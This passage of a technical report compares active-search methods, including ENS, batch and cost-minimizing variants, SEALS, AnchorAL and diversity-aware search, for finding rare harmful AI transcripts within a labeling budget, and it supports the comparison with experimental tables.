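ENS therefore picks a linked transcript. With two labels left, it would still do so, because a linked transcript scores 0.80 and the isolated one 0.70. With one label left, it would pick the isolated transcript, which scores 0.5 compared with 0.2 for a linked one.

The score of 1.30 is too low. A company that started with the isolated transcript could test one linked transcript next and use the result to decide what to test after that, which would find 1.54 positives on average. ENS still makes the right choice here, but in general it undervalues plans that depend on later results. It would also miss the map in the hardness proof, where labels are informative only in combination.

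A simple implementation would update the whole pool twice for every candidate. For the transcripts, that means about two trillion probabilities per choice. But with a nearest-neighbor classifier, each label changes only a few probabilities. Jiang and colleagues also calculate upper bounds on the scores, as in the lookahead method, which let them discard over 98 percent of the candidates in drug searches.

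### How much planning adds to the greedy policy

Jiang and colleagues tested ENS on 120 drug-screening problems. Each pool contained 200 to 1,488 compounds that act on a biological target and 100,000 others presumed inactive. Each search started from one positive and used 500 labels. The table shows the average number of positives found with two ways of encoding a compound's chemical structure. The classifier in the second column first received labels for about 5,000 random compounds and then selected the 500 compounds most likely to be positive.

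| Encoding | Classifier | Greedy | Lookahead of two | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECFP4 | 189 | 289 | 297 | 303 |
| GpiDAPH3 | 134 | 255 | 261 | 276 |

ENS found only 5 and 8 percent more positives than the greedy policy. Random labeling would have found at most seven, so nearly all of the improvement over random labeling came from updating the model after each label, which the greedy policy also does. Some classes had fewer than 500 positives, which limits how many any policy can find, so the differences might be larger if those classes had more.

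Two other collections show how much the gain depends on the pool. Jiang and colleagues report results for a collection of 118,678 alloys, of which 4 percent can form metallic glass. An earlier paper by Jiang and colleagues reports results for a slightly larger version of the previous section's collection of computer science papers, again with one conference as the target. Each row gives the positives found when ENS planned for exactly that row's number of labels.

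| Labels | Alloys, greedy | Alloys, ENS | Papers, greedy | Papers, ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.8 | 94.5 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| 300 | 273 | 279 | 80.5 | 105 |
| 500 | 450 | 466 | 141 | 189 |
| 700 | 633 | 645 | 209 | 259 |
| 900 | 798 | 815 | 273 | 308 |

With 500 labels, ENS found 34 percent more papers than the greedy policy but only 4 percent more alloys. The greedy policy was right 90 percent of the time on the alloys, so no policy could have beaten it by more than 11 percent. On the papers it was right only 28 percent of the time, which left much more room for improvement.

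ENS explores first and collects later, so it can find fewer positives than the greedy policy early in a search. On the papers, it was behind for about the first 80 labels. If the company cuts the budget during this phase, it may lose the benefit of ENS entirely. When ENS planned for 900 alloys but stopped after 100, it had found 89.0 positives, slightly fewer than the greedy policy. Smaller planning errors may matter less. On the papers, a search that planned for 700 labels had found 188 positives after 500, compared with 189 for one that planned for 500.

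### Labeling in batches

Several experts can read at the same time, so the company will probably hand out transcripts in batches. It must choose each whole batch before seeing any of its labels. In *Efficient nonmyopic batch active search*, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) study how many fewer positives a search finds because of this.

The loss from choosing labels in batches instead of one at a time, called the *adaptivity gap*, can be large. For a budget of T labels and batches of size b, there are pools in which the best one-at-a-time policy finds on the order of b/log T times as many positives as the best batch policy. The proof uses a pool in which a large group of positives lies at the end of a branching path, and each label shows which branch to take next. A hundred labels chosen one at a time can follow the path for 100 steps, but a single batch of 100 can cover every possible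 branch for only six steps, because the number of branches doubles at each step.

The theorem describes specially built pools, so it doesn't predict the loss on real ones. Jiang and colleagues measured that loss on ten of the drug-screening problems, again with 500 labels:

| Batch size | Greedy | ENS, assuming positive | ENS, assuming negative | Batch-ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 295 | 295 | 295 |
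| 5 | 268 | 269 | 294 | 301 |
| 25 | 257 | 210 | 281 | 289 |
| 50 | 240 | 185 | 269 | 281 |
| 100 | 208 | 149 | 241 | 264 |

The policies in the two middle columns build a batch one item at a time. After choosing an item, the policy assumes a label for it, updates the probabilities, and chooses the next. If it assumes that every pending label is positive, the probabilities of similar items rise and the batch fills up with near-copies. Assuming negative labels lowers those probabilities, which favors items unlike the ones already chosen. Suppose two similar transcripts each have a 0.6 chance of being harmful and an unrelated one has a 0.5 chance. Once the first is in the batch and assumed negative, the second's chance might fall to 0.3, so the policy chooses the unrelated transcript next.

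This assumption also has some theoretical support. As long as a negative label never raises another item's probability, a batch that the greedy policy builds this way has at least 63 percent of the highest possible chance of containing at least one positive. Finding at least one positive is a weaker goal than finding many, though, and the assumption did not help the greedy policy in practice. At every batch size, it found exactly as many positives as taking the most likely items did.

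Batch-ENS, the best policy overall, draws 32 random sets of labels for the items already in the batch, whose true labels are still pending. It then adds the item that most increases the expected final total of positives, averaged over those sets. With batches of 100, it lost 11 percent of its positives while the greedy policy lost 23 percent, so Batch-ENS's advantage grew from 9 to 27 percent. Mixing uncertain items into a greedy batch found fewer positives than the plain greedy policy at every batch size tested, even with the best mixing ratio.

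The company would probably lose less than the policies did in the experiment, because a batch of 100 was a fifth of the experiment's budget but would be only 2 percent of the company's 5,000 labels. When batches were 2 percent of the experiment's budget, or 10 labels, the greedy policy lost only six positives and batch-ENS lost none.

### Finding a set number of positives

Sometimes the company needs a certain number of positives and wants to pay for as few labels as possible. For example, it might want 100 harmful transcripts to test a new safeguard. Jiang, Moseley and Garnett (2019), in *Cost effective active search*, adapt the idea behind ENS to this problem. If the search still needs r positives, their policy labels the item x with the lowest value of

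1 + p·m⁺ + (1 − p)·m⁻,

where p is the probability that x is positive, m⁺ is the expected number of further labels if it is, and m⁻ is the expected number if it isn't.

To estimate m⁺ or m⁻, the policy goes down the updated ranking, adding probabilities until their sum reaches the number of positives still needed. If the search needs two more positives and the highest probabilities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, the first three add up to 1.8. Half of the fourth brings the sum to 2, so the estimate is 3.5 labels.

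The table shows the average number of labels needed on nine of the drug-screening problems. The version of ENS here always planned as if 30 labels were left after its next choice.

| Positives wanted | Greedy | Lookahead of two | ENS | Cost-minimizing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 216 | 72 | 59 | 56 |
| 100 | 414 | 156 | 135 | 113 |
| 150 | 503 | 243 | 208 | 185 |
| 200 | 587 | 322 | 283 | 255 |

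On the drug data, the cost-minimizing policy needed less than half as many labels as the greedy policy for every target. On the alloys, it saved only about 8 percent on average. The drug result is surprising because the greedy policy did much better on almost the same problems with a fixed budget, finding 270 positives with 500 labels. A few very long searches probably explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues observe that the greedy policy uses up the positives near a known one and can then take a long time to find another group. Such a search ends after 500 labels when the budget is fixed but has to continue when the target is fixed, so a few of them can raise the average a great deal.

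The version that did best on the drug data planned for at most 20 more positives, even when it had to find 200. The ranking usually improves as the search finds positives, so a long plan overestimates how many more labels the search will need. It also relies more on a model that may be wrong. According to the NeurIPS review summary for *Cost Effective Active Search* (2019), the reviewers' main reservation was that the theory assumes labels are independent after the next choice, which may be unrealistic. They accepted the paper mostly because the method worked well in experiments and some assumption is needed to make the problem tractable.

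### Training a network to imitate ENS

ENS becomes slow in very large pools. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* replaces its calculation with a small neural network that scores each item from four numbers:

- its probability of being positive
- the number of labels left
- the total probability of its nearest unlabeled neighbors
- how similar those neighbors are to it

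The number of neighbors grows with the remaining budget, so the network can favor an item in the middle of a large unexplored group when many labels are left, and the item most likely to be positive when few are left.

The network trained on small artificial pools. In each round, it searched a few pools, ENS supplied the choice it would have made at each step, and the network trained on all the choices collected so far. Because the network did the searching, its training included situations that its own mistakes led to and that ENS would have avoided. In a test on clothing images, the full method found 86 positives, compared with 60 for a network trained only on ENS's own searches.

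The table gives the average number of positives found with 100 labels. Each search started from one positive and one negative.

| Task | Pool size | Greedy | ENS | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | Under 70,000 | 52 | 88 | 86 |
| Alloys | 106,810 | 89 | 91 | 90 |
| Drugs, small pools | About 100,000 | 81 | 87 | 85 |
| Drug-like molecules | Over 1.5 million | 11 | Too slow | 16 |
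| Drugs, large pools | 6.7 million | 37 | Too slow | 40 |

The large drug pools, with 0.03 percent positives, are the closest in prevalence to the transcript pool. Planning found about three more positives there, but the standard errors of the two averages were 3.8 and 4.5, so this is weak evidence for planning at this prevalence. Even the greedy policy found 37 positives, while 100 random labels would find 0.03 on average.

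Each choice in the large pools took 37 minutes, compared with an estimated 10 hours for ENS. If the time is proportional to pool size, a choice among a million transcripts would take about 5.5 minutes, and 5,000 choices would take 19 days. Choosing transcripts in batches or searching only the ones that a judge model flags would take much less time.

Two papers from 2026 study related problems, but neither proposes a new way to collect many positives within a budget. Silcock and Löwe want a classifier that also works on new documents. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* studies how to find a single positive and proves that a method that reliably learns a class can also find one of its members. If the method labeled only negatives, it could not tell the class from an empty one. The proof requires positives to be common enough that missing all of them would noticeably lower accuracy, and positives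 in the transcript pool are too rare for that.

### What regret bounds promise

Another group of policies comes from *bandit problems*, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Nguyen and colleagues describe active search as a bandit problem in which the player can choose each option only once and similar options have related payoffs.

Vanchinathan, Marfurt and colleagues (2015), in *Discovering Valuable Items from Massive Data*, propose a policy of this kind called GP-Select. It uses a Gaussian process, a model that gives each item a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation shrinks as similar items receive labels. GP-Select labels the item with the highest

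μ + √β·σ,

where β controls how much the policy explores. With √β = 1, an item with μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3 scores 0.40 and beats one with μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.05, which scores 0.35.

This works only if σ measures how little the model knows about that part of the pool. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* tested a similar rule that used √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a label that is positive with probability p. An item in an unexplored region and an item among 50 labeled neighbors get the same value if they have the same p. With the smallest bonus, the rule found the same average number of positives as the greedy policy on every task. With the largest bonus, it did worse on several, probably because it began to prefer uncertain items to nearly certain positives.

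Theorists judge bandit policies by their *regret*, which here is the number of positives that a searcher who knew every label would have found, minus the number that the policy finds. Vanchinathan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, GP-Select's regret after B labels is at most

√(C₁·B·β_B·C_K).

C₁ depends on the noise in the labels, and β_B is the value of β at label B. The theorem sets β at 2R + 300·C_K·log³(t/δ) for label t, where C_K measures how varied the pool is according to the model's similarity measure, and R limits how sharply values can differ between similar items. If C_K and R stay fixed, the bound grows more slowly than the number of labels, so the average regret per label approaches zero. The bound does not depend directly on the size of the pool.

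The bound is too loose to be useful for a search like the company's. With 5,000 labels, δ = 0.05, a noise level of 0.1 and an unrealistically low C_K of 1, it allows a regret of about 63,000 positives in a pool that contains 500. Vanchinathan and colleagues say that their β is very conservative and recommend a smaller one in practice, but this guarantee then no longer applies. C_K can also grow quickly in high-dimensional embeddings. For one common similarity measure, the known upper bound on C_K is proportional to (log n)^(d+1) for n items and d dimensions.

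*Adaptive Sampling for Discovery* (2022) gives a bound for a different policy, which weighs the expected loss from choosing an item against the information gained from its label. The bound is larger, and therefore weaker, when the searcher knows less about which items are best, which is also when the search is hardest. In the imitation experiments, this policy was fast enough for only two sets of tasks. It found 49 disease hotspots and 52 clothing images, while the greedy policy found 48 and 52. ENS, which has no such guarantee, found 58 and 88.

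*Regret Bounds for Gaussian-Process Optimization in Large Domains* (2021) derives bounds that remain informative when the searcher can test only a tiny part of the pool. The bounds apply to how close the search comes to the best value, not to how many good items it finds.

### When the greedy policy is good enough

The greedy policy is a reasonable default when most of its selections are positive, as with the alloys, or when only a few labels remain. It is also adequate when labeling one item reveals little about the others.

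Planning is more likely to be worthwhile when the greedy policy's success rate is low, the positives form several separate groups, or the experts work in large batches. The company can test this on an old set of labeled transcripts by hiding the labels, running both policies and counting the positives each finds.

The order of labeling hardly matters if the company has enough labels for every transcript with a noticeable chance of being harmful. All the ENS scores will then be nearly equal, because the total number of positives predicted by a consistent model, averaged over the possible answers, is the same whichever item the company labels, even though a single answer can raise or lower it. With 5,000 labels for 500 positives, the company could have nearly enough if its classifier ranks most of the harmful transcripts highly.

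When the probabilities were wrong, planning did slightly worse than the greedy policy in the three-item example. In a longer search it can do far worse. Suppose the company has 100 labels left and plenty of fraud-like transcripts, each with a 0.3 chance of being harmful. The pool also contains hundreds of unexplored groups of 50 similar transcripts. The model gives each group a 10 percent chance of being entirely harmful, but the true chance is 0.05 percent. The greedy policy labels the fraud-like transcripts and finds 30 positives on average. ENS tests one unexplored group after another until only three labels are left, and finds about three positives on average.

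After the first few dozen negatives, a better model would assign such groups a low probability of being harmful. The nearest-neighbor formula from the previous section can't do this, because it assigns 0.1 to items without labeled neighbors however many negatives turn up elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues warn that planning may hurt when the model is wrong, and they leave designing more robust policies as an open problem.

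The company should therefore set the probability for unexplored transcripts near its best estimate of the prevalence, not at 0.1. During the search, it should also compare predictions with results, separately for exploratory choices and likely positives. If the model predicted 20 positives among the last 200 exploratory labels and the experts found only one, the company should correct the probabilities or switch to the greedy policy.

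## Searching pools of millions or billions of items

New labels change the classifier, so a search normally rescores every unlabeled item after each batch. Training takes little time if only a few items have labels, but scoring takes longer as the pool grows. In the ImageNet experiment by Coleman and colleagues, the greedy policy needed 43 seconds of computing for a search with 2,000 labels, and all but 0.6 seconds went to scoring the pool.

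How much this matters depends on how long it takes to score one item. In that experiment, logistic regression on stored embeddings took about 3.5 millionths of a second per image. At that speed, rescoring the company's million transcripts would take a few seconds, and rescoring them for each of 50 batches of 100 labels would take about three minutes in all. But if the classifier were a language model that took a tenth of a second to read a transcript, one pass would take 28 hours and 50 passes would take 58 days. Even logistic regression becomes slow when there are billions of items. On a pool of 10 billion images, each round of uncertainty sampling took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of processor cores.

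### Rescoring less often

Larger batches save computing time but lower recall. Ghelani, Cormack and Smucker, in *Refresh Strategies in Continuous Active Learning*, measured this trade-off on ten topics in a collection of 290,099 documents. When the number of labels equaled the number of relevant documents, recall was 75 percent with rescoring after every label, 70.4 percent with batches of 100, and 71.5 percent with batches that started at one document and gradually grew. A search with 10,000 labels took 49 minutes with rescoring after every label and less than a minute with growing batches.

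They also tried retraining after every label but rescoring only the 1,000 documents that ranked highest in the last full scan, with a new full scan every 100 labels. Recall was as good as with a full scan after every label, but the search was only 20 percent faster, because training took most of the time in a pool of this size. Only scoring time grows with the pool, so the method should save more time in larger pools.

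### Considering only the neighbors of labeled items

The method that Coleman and colleagues propose, SEALS, never scores most of the pool:

1. Compute an embedding of every item once, and build an index that can quickly find an item's nearest neighbors.
2. Look up the k nearest neighbors of each seed and each initial negative. These neighbors are the first candidates.
3. Train the classifier on the labeled items.
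4. Score only the candidates, and have the expert label the ones that the selection rule ranks highest.
5. Remove the newly labeled items from the candidates and add their k nearest neighbors.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the label budget runs out.

The number of candidates can't exceed k times the number of labeled items. With k = 100 and 2,000 labels, the limit is 200,000, but the greedy search on ImageNet considered only about 38,000 images because many labeled images shared neighbors. In the transcript pool, 5,000 labels could bring in up to 500,000 candidates, or half the pool, although shared neighbors would probably keep the number much lower.

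The table compares SEALS with a full scan after 2,000 labels. The third selection rule, information density, multiplies an item's uncertainty by its average similarity to the other items, so a full scan has to compare every pair of items.

| Pool | Selection rule | Recall, full scan | Recall, SEALS | Share of pool SEALS considered | Time, full scan | Time, SEALS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Greedy | 74.5% | 74.2% | 6.0% | 43 s | 12 s |
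| ImageNet | Uncertainty | 57.2% | 56.9% | 6.6% | 45 s | 12 s |
| ImageNet | Information density | 50.8% | 50.9% | 6.9% | 4,655 s | 105 s |
| OpenImages | Greedy | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0.8% | 285 s | 82 s |
| OpenImages | Uncertainty | 35.0% | 35.1% | 0.8% | 295 s | 81 s |
| OpenImages | Information density | – | 29.3% | 0.9% | Over 24 hours | 130 s |

Recall hardly changed. SEALS saved the most time with information density, the slowest rule, for which the full scan of OpenImages had not finished its first round after 24 hours. With the greedy policy on ImageNet, SEALS made scoring 29 times faster but the whole search only 3.6 times faster, because looking up neighbors took 10 of the search's 12 seconds. A better index than the simple one used in the experiment would reduce this time.

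On the pool of 10 billion images, SEALS considered only about 0.1 percent and finished each round in seconds on one machine with 24 processor cores. It found about 100 times as many positives as random labeling. Nobody knows how many positives the pool contained, so the recall of SEALS is unknown. With uncertainty sampling, the classifier was almost as good as with a full scan, but with the greedy policy it was poor. Coleman and colleagues think the greedy policy picked many near-duplicates, which did little to improve the classifier.

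Unmerged near-duplicates can also keep a search that relies on neighbors from reaching other items. If k is 50 and the pool holds 100 copies of one jailbreak, the 50 nearest neighbors of each copy could all be other copies, so labeling all 100 would add no candidates from outside the group.

### A guarantee under ideal conditions

Coleman and colleagues prove that considering only neighbors need not require many extra labels. The proof covers a modified version of SEALS and makes these assumptions, where d is the number of dimensions in the embedding:

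- The classes are linearly separable, which means that a flat boundary has all the positives on one side and all the negatives on the other.
- The searcher can request a label for any point in the embedding space, even if the pool has no item there.
- Any two points within a distance δ of each other are neighbors.
- The search starts from at least d − 1 labeled points, which must be varied.

The method then estimates the direction of the boundary to within an error of ε, using a number of labels at most proportional to

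d · (γ/δ + log(dδ / (ε · min(σ, 1)))).

Here γ is the largest distance from a starting point to the region spanned by the starting points with the opposite label, and σ measures how varied the starting points are. The first term covers a slow phase in which each step moves a search δ closer to the boundary. Once a search is close, each step halves the remaining distance, which gives the logarithm. The best methods that can choose any point also need a number of labels proportional to d · log(1/ε), so most of the extra labels come from the slow phase.

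The company can learn little about its own search from this. With a 256-dimensional embedding, it would need at least 255 labeled starting points, and if γ were ten times δ, the first term alone would be 2,560 labels. The theorem also bounds the classifier's error, not the number of positives the search misses.

The assumptions also rule out scattered positives. If the boundary is flat and the searcher can label any point, the positives form one connected region, and a search can get from any positive to any other. Real pools have gaps between items, so a search may not be able to do this.

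### Positives that the search cannot reach

SEALS can select an item only if it is among the k nearest neighbors of some labeled item. It cannot select a positive outside those neighborhoods, even one the classifier would score highly. Suppose ten transcripts about forging medical records are close only to each other and to harmless conversations about medicine. A search that starts from fraud seeds can reach them only if it happens to label one of those harmless conversations first.

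An unusual transcript may also not be among the 100 nearest neighbors of any other transcript, even though it has 100 nearest neighbors of its own.

Coleman and colleagues studied this by linking neighboring positives in each class and finding the largest connected group. SEALS produced better classifiers for classes in which this group was large and the paths between its members were short. Unlike the tightly clustered ImageNet classes, those in OpenImages were often fragmented, as these examples show:

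| Class | Positives | Share in largest group | Recall, full scan | Recall, SEALS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis | 259 | 93% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Monster truck | 286 | 84% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| Thumb | 895 | 26% | 13.8% | 9.3% |
| Electric blue | 1,180 | 19% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| White | 1,494 | 3% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The full scan also did badly on the scattered classes, so limiting the candidates was not the main problem. It is hard to learn what "white" images have in common from an embedding that groups images by the objects they show. But the limit did matter for some classes, such as "thumb", where SEALS found about a third fewer positives than the full scan.

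Increasing k makes more positives reachable but requires more scoring. On OpenImages, raising k from 100 to 1,000 increased the classifier's mean average precision from 0.386 to 0.395, compared with 0.399 for the full scan.

A test on text also shows that positives can be connected and still be hard to find. The pool contained 14 million sentences from book reviews, 3.2 percent of which were spoilers. With k = 100, almost 97 percent of the spoilers belonged to one connected group. SEALS and the full scan had similar recall, but after 2,000 labels neither produced a better classifier than random labeling. The spoilers were spread across the whole embedding, probably because a spoiler has more in common with other sentences about the same book than with spoilers about other books. Harmful transcripts could be just as spread out.

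To reduce the risk of unreachable positives, the company can start with varied seeds and, after every tenth batch, score the whole pool and add the highest-ranked transcripts to the candidates. With stored embeddings and a simple classifier, each scan would take only seconds.

### Drawing a new subpool for each batch

A search can also save time by scoring only a sample of the pool. *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) describes this as the general way to reduce computation. *Cleaning the Pool* (2025) notes that many selection methods need a fixed sample when the pool is very large. Its own method works through the pool in subsets, which saves memory but takes more computation than ordinary batch selection.

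Random samples work badly when positives are rare. Suppose the company scored a new random sample of 10,000 transcripts before each of its 50 batches. The first sample would contain about five harmful transcripts. About 60 percent of the harmful transcripts would appear in none of the 50 samples, so even a perfect classifier could not exceed 40 percent recall on average.

*AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) uses labeled items to choose a better subpool. Before each batch, it picks ten labeled positives and ten labeled negatives as anchors, favoring items that are far apart, and retrieves the 50 nearest unlabeled neighbors of each anchor. This gives at most 1,000 candidates, however large the pool is. In SEALS, the candidate set keeps growing, and after a while each batch changes only a small part of it.

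Lesci and Vlachos tested the method with language models as classifiers, which makes scoring computationally intensive. The table shows a task in which 0.09 percent of the items were positive. Each run lasted up to six hours, used uncertainty sampling, and labeled 25 items at a time. The score summarizes F1 for the rare class over the part of the run that the three faster methods all completed.

| Method | Labels within six hours | Time spent selecting | Score at equal labels |
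|---|---|---|---|
| AnchorAL | 3,700 | 4 minutes | 64.9 |
| Random subpool of 10,000 | 3,600 | 29 minutes | 54.3 |
| SEALS | 3,200 | 85 minutes | 63.7 |
| Full scan | 475 | 6 hours | – |

On one task, AnchorAL was much faster than SEALS but scored only slightly higher. SEALS scored slightly higher on two of the other three tasks. AnchorAL also found more positives in the first 1,000 labels, averaged over three selection rules. None of those rules was the greedy policy, so the size of AnchorAL's advantage in an active search is unknown.

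The choice of anchors strongly affects performance. When Lesci and Vlachos replaced the anchored subpool with a random one of similar size, the score on this task fell from 73.5 to 33.6. Retrieving 5,000 neighbors per anchor instead of 50 lowered it from 73.5 to 68.3, probably because most of the extra neighbors were negatives. Positives can still be unreachable with anchors, because an item must be near a labeled one to become a candidate.

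### Cheaper models and stored embeddings

A smaller model can also make scoring each item faster. *Selection via Proxy* (Coleman, Yeh and colleagues, 2019) uses a small model to select the items to label and trains the large model only at the end. On 3.6 million Amazon reviews, this made selection up to 42 times faster without significantly increasing the large model's error. But half of the reviews were positive, and the experiments labeled at least a tenth of the pool. The small model must also still score every item. Its mistakes would matter more in active search, because the items it selects are the result of the search and not just training data for a better model.

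Another option is to score everything once with a fast model and use a slower classifier to rescore only the best candidates. The loose judge filter described earlier would leave about 50,500 transcripts. A classifier that took a tenth of a second per transcript could rescore those in 1.4 hours instead of 28. But this fixes the set of candidates, whereas SEALS can add new ones as it goes.

Stored embeddings are usually the better choice for a pool the size of the company's. A large model reads each transcript once, and a simple classifier then uses only the stored numbers. Lesci and Vlachos estimate that embedding a pool takes about as much computation as one round of ordinary active learning, so a search with 50 rounds soon saves more computation than the embedding required. A million embeddings of 768 numbers each take up about 3 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary computer's memory, and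 the company can reuse them in later searches. If it already runs every transcript through a model for another purpose, it may be able to save embeddings from that model with little extra work.

The price of reading the pool depends on the length of the transcripts. If they average 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the pool contains a billion tokens. One pass would cost $100 with a model priced at $0.10 per million tokens and $5,000 with one priced at $5. Rereading the whole pool after each of 50 batches would multiply either cost by 50.

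If the company stores the embeddings and uses the greedy policy, it can rescore all million transcripts after every batch. Limiting the candidates becomes worthwhile if the company uses a slower policy. For example, with a tenth as many candidates to score, the network that imitates ENS would need about half a minute per choice instead of 5.5 minutes.

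## When the search stays near what it has already found

A company that rescores all million transcripts after every batch may still spend most of its labels in one part of the pool, even though it could select any transcript. Each positive raises the scores of similar transcripts, so the greedy policy labels those next, and any new positives raise the scores of their own neighbors. Transcripts elsewhere keep their low scores because no expert has labeled anything near them. *Tunnel vision* is a search's tendency to keep selecting items close to positives it already has.

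The nearest-neighbor classifier described earlier shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the company sets an unexplored transcript's probability of being positive to the prevalence, 0.0005. If a transcript's only labeled neighbor is positive, its probability is (0.0005 + 1) / 2, or about 50 percent. If the experts then label its other 49 neighbors and find them all harmless, its probability is still 1.0005 / 51, or about 2 percent, which is 39 times that of an unexplored transcript. The greedy policy will therefore label every transcript that has a known positive among its 50 nearest neighbors before it labels any unexplored transcript.

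### High recall with most kinds missing

Suppose that 400 of the 500 harmful transcripts involve fraud and form one group, and that the other 100 form ten groups of ten, each a different kind of harm. A search that finds all the fraud and nothing else has a recall of 80 percent. Its *recall by kind*, which measures recall separately for each kind of harm, is 100 percent for fraud and zero for the other ten. The average over the eleven kinds is 9 percent.

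Setting aside some labels for random exploration of the whole pool hardly helps. The missing positives make up one in 10,000 transcripts, so 500 random labels would find 0.05 of them on average. The company has to explore where missing positives are more common. If the loose judge filter described earlier catches the other kinds of harm as well as it catches fraud, it will keep about 98 of the 100 missing positives among some 50,000 flagged transcripts. Labeling 500 of those at random would find about one missing positive on average, which is enough to start a search of a new group.

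### The missed cluster effect

Uncertainty sampling keeps refining the boundary that the classifier first draws around the positives it has, so it never selects a separate group of positives far on the negative side for labeling. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007) call this the *missed cluster effect* in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*. In their experiments with uncertainty sampling on Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant stories were in missed clusters after 100 rounds.

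Positives that a classifier scores near zero are *unknown unknowns*, items that it gets wrong with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling will not select them because it picks items with scores near one half, and the greedy policy will not select them because it picks items with the highest scores.

Velipasaoglu and colleagues tried to direct the search with words. After 50 rounds, their program looked for words that were much more common in the labeled stories than in the rest of the pool, and kept the ten that came closest to appearing in half of the labeled stories. It then searched only stories containing at least one of the ten words, updating the list every round. They reasoned that a word from the known positives might also occur, alongside different words, in a missed cluster. In one category, the restricted set was 15 times as rich in relevant stories as the unlabeled pool, and the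 classifier was wrongly rejecting most of them. The method raised the classifier's recall in that category from 54 to about 69 percent, compared with 77 percent for a classifier trained on every label.

Across 43 categories, the average relative gain in recall was only 5.1 percent. The strong gains came in categories that made up between 0.04 and 4.3 percent of the stories, and smaller categories showed no gain. A search for a very small category finds few positives, probably too few to learn useful words from. The harmful transcripts as a whole are just above the 0.04 percent limit, but each small group, at 0.001 percent of the pool, is far below it.

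### The unit-square experiment

Planning ahead can also lead a search beyond the first group of positives it finds. Jiang and colleagues tested this by scattering 500 points at random over a unit square. A point was positive if it lay within 0.25 of the center or of any corner. On average, about 98 positives were in the center and another 98 were in the four corners combined, with negatives separating the groups. Each search started from the point nearest the center and could label 200 points, slightly more than the average number of positives.

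The two-step lookahead search used most of its first 100 labels in the center and rarely found positives in the corners. ENS used many of its early labels at the edge of the central group and some in the corners. It left many near-certain positives in the center for the second half, when exploring was less useful. Over 100 repetitions, ENS found about 40 more positives on average.

This shows how a short lookahead can keep a search near what it has already found, which is also the subject of the lookahead theorem. But a search that explored the square would still find positives often, because about one point in four outside the center was positive, compared with one in 10,000 transcripts outside the fraud group.

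ENS also does not reward variety. It leaves a group only if the expected number of positives is higher elsewhere. In a similar square, Nguyen and Garnett show that ENS took a disproportionate share of its positives from the center, where they were most common and easiest to identify.

### Giving less credit for more of the same

Nguyen and Garnett change the goal instead of the amount of planning. They score a search by

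u(D) = Σ f_c(m_c),

where m_c is the number of positives of kind c among the labels D, and the sum covers every kind of positive. The function f_c rises with each positive, but by less each time. Their main choice is f_c(m) = log(m + 1).

Suppose the company has found 300 fraud transcripts and nothing else. Another fraud transcript adds log(302/301), or 0.0033. The first example of a new kind adds log 2, or 0.69, about 209 times as much. So a transcript with a 1 percent chance of being a new kind of harm is a better choice for the last label than one that is certain to be fraud.

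Even this score does not make random exploration worthwhile. A random transcript has a 0.01 percent chance of belonging to one of the missing kinds, so it adds 0.00007 on average, less than a transcript with a 3 percent chance of being fraud. The score can favor variety only if the classifier gives some transcripts a noticeably higher chance of belonging to a missing kind.

Because the hardness theorem also covers this score, Nguyen and Garnett approximate the optimal policy. Their method, diversity-aware search (DAS), adapts ENS to the new score:

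1. For each candidate item, suppose that it has each possible label in turn (harmless, or one of the kinds of positive), and update the other probabilities.
2. Build a final batch that uses all the remaining labels. Add items one at a time, always choosing the one that most increases Σ f_c(m_c + e_c), where e_c is the expected number of positives of kind c in the batch.
3. Average the resulting totals over the candidate's possible labels, weighted by their probabilities. Label the candidate with the highest average.

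In step 2, once the batch contains several likely fraud transcripts, another one adds little, so a less certain transcript of a different kind can take its place. Adding items one at a time gives at least 63 percent of the highest total any batch could reach.

### Comparing the remedies

Nguyen and Garnett tested DAS against several other ways to spread a search. Each search could label 500 items, and the positives were of nine kinds. In the drug data, each kind acted on a different biological target, and positives made up 2 percent of the pool. In the collection of computer science papers, each kind came from a different conference or journal, and positives made up 31 percent.

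The table converts each policy's average logarithmic score into the number of positives per kind that would give the same score if the search had found equally many of every kind.

| Policy | Drugs | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| ENS, counting all positives equally | 3.6 | 36 |
| Covering as much of the pool's variety as possible | 3.6 | 11 |
| Rewarding distance from items already labeled | 7.0 | 34 |
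| Greedy, taking the kinds in turn | 7.0 | 38 |
| Greedy, using the logarithmic score | 7.3 | 43 |
| DAS, using the logarithmic score | 12.4 | 45 |

DAS did best on both collections, but it found fewer positives than ENS. On the drugs, ENS found 415 positives and DAS found 269, or 35 percent fewer. (Nguyen and Garnett print the same total of 269 for a search with 14 kinds, so one of the two figures may be a misprint.) On the papers, ENS found 459 and DAS found 434, only 6 percent fewer. A square-root function, which penalizes repetition less than the logarithm does, gave a compromise on the drugs, with 304 positives and the equivalent of 9.4 per kind.

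Before choosing a policy, the company should therefore decide how useful an additional fraud transcript is. Losing a third of the transcripts is a serious loss if the company needs 400 examples to train a filter, but it matters very little if the company wants to know how its model fails.

DAS also requires a list of the kinds in advance, as do the two greedy policies in the table. The company could add a kind called "other" for harms that fit no existing description and split it when several similar transcripts turn up. But positives were 40 times as common in the drug data as among the transcripts, so DAS had many more examples to learn from there.

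**Distance penalties** do not require a list of kinds. The distance-based policy in the table, from Vanchinathan and colleagues, adds a bonus for items unlike those already labeled. Most unusual transcripts are harmless, so a large bonus wastes labels on them, but with a small bonus the search keeps selecting fraud.

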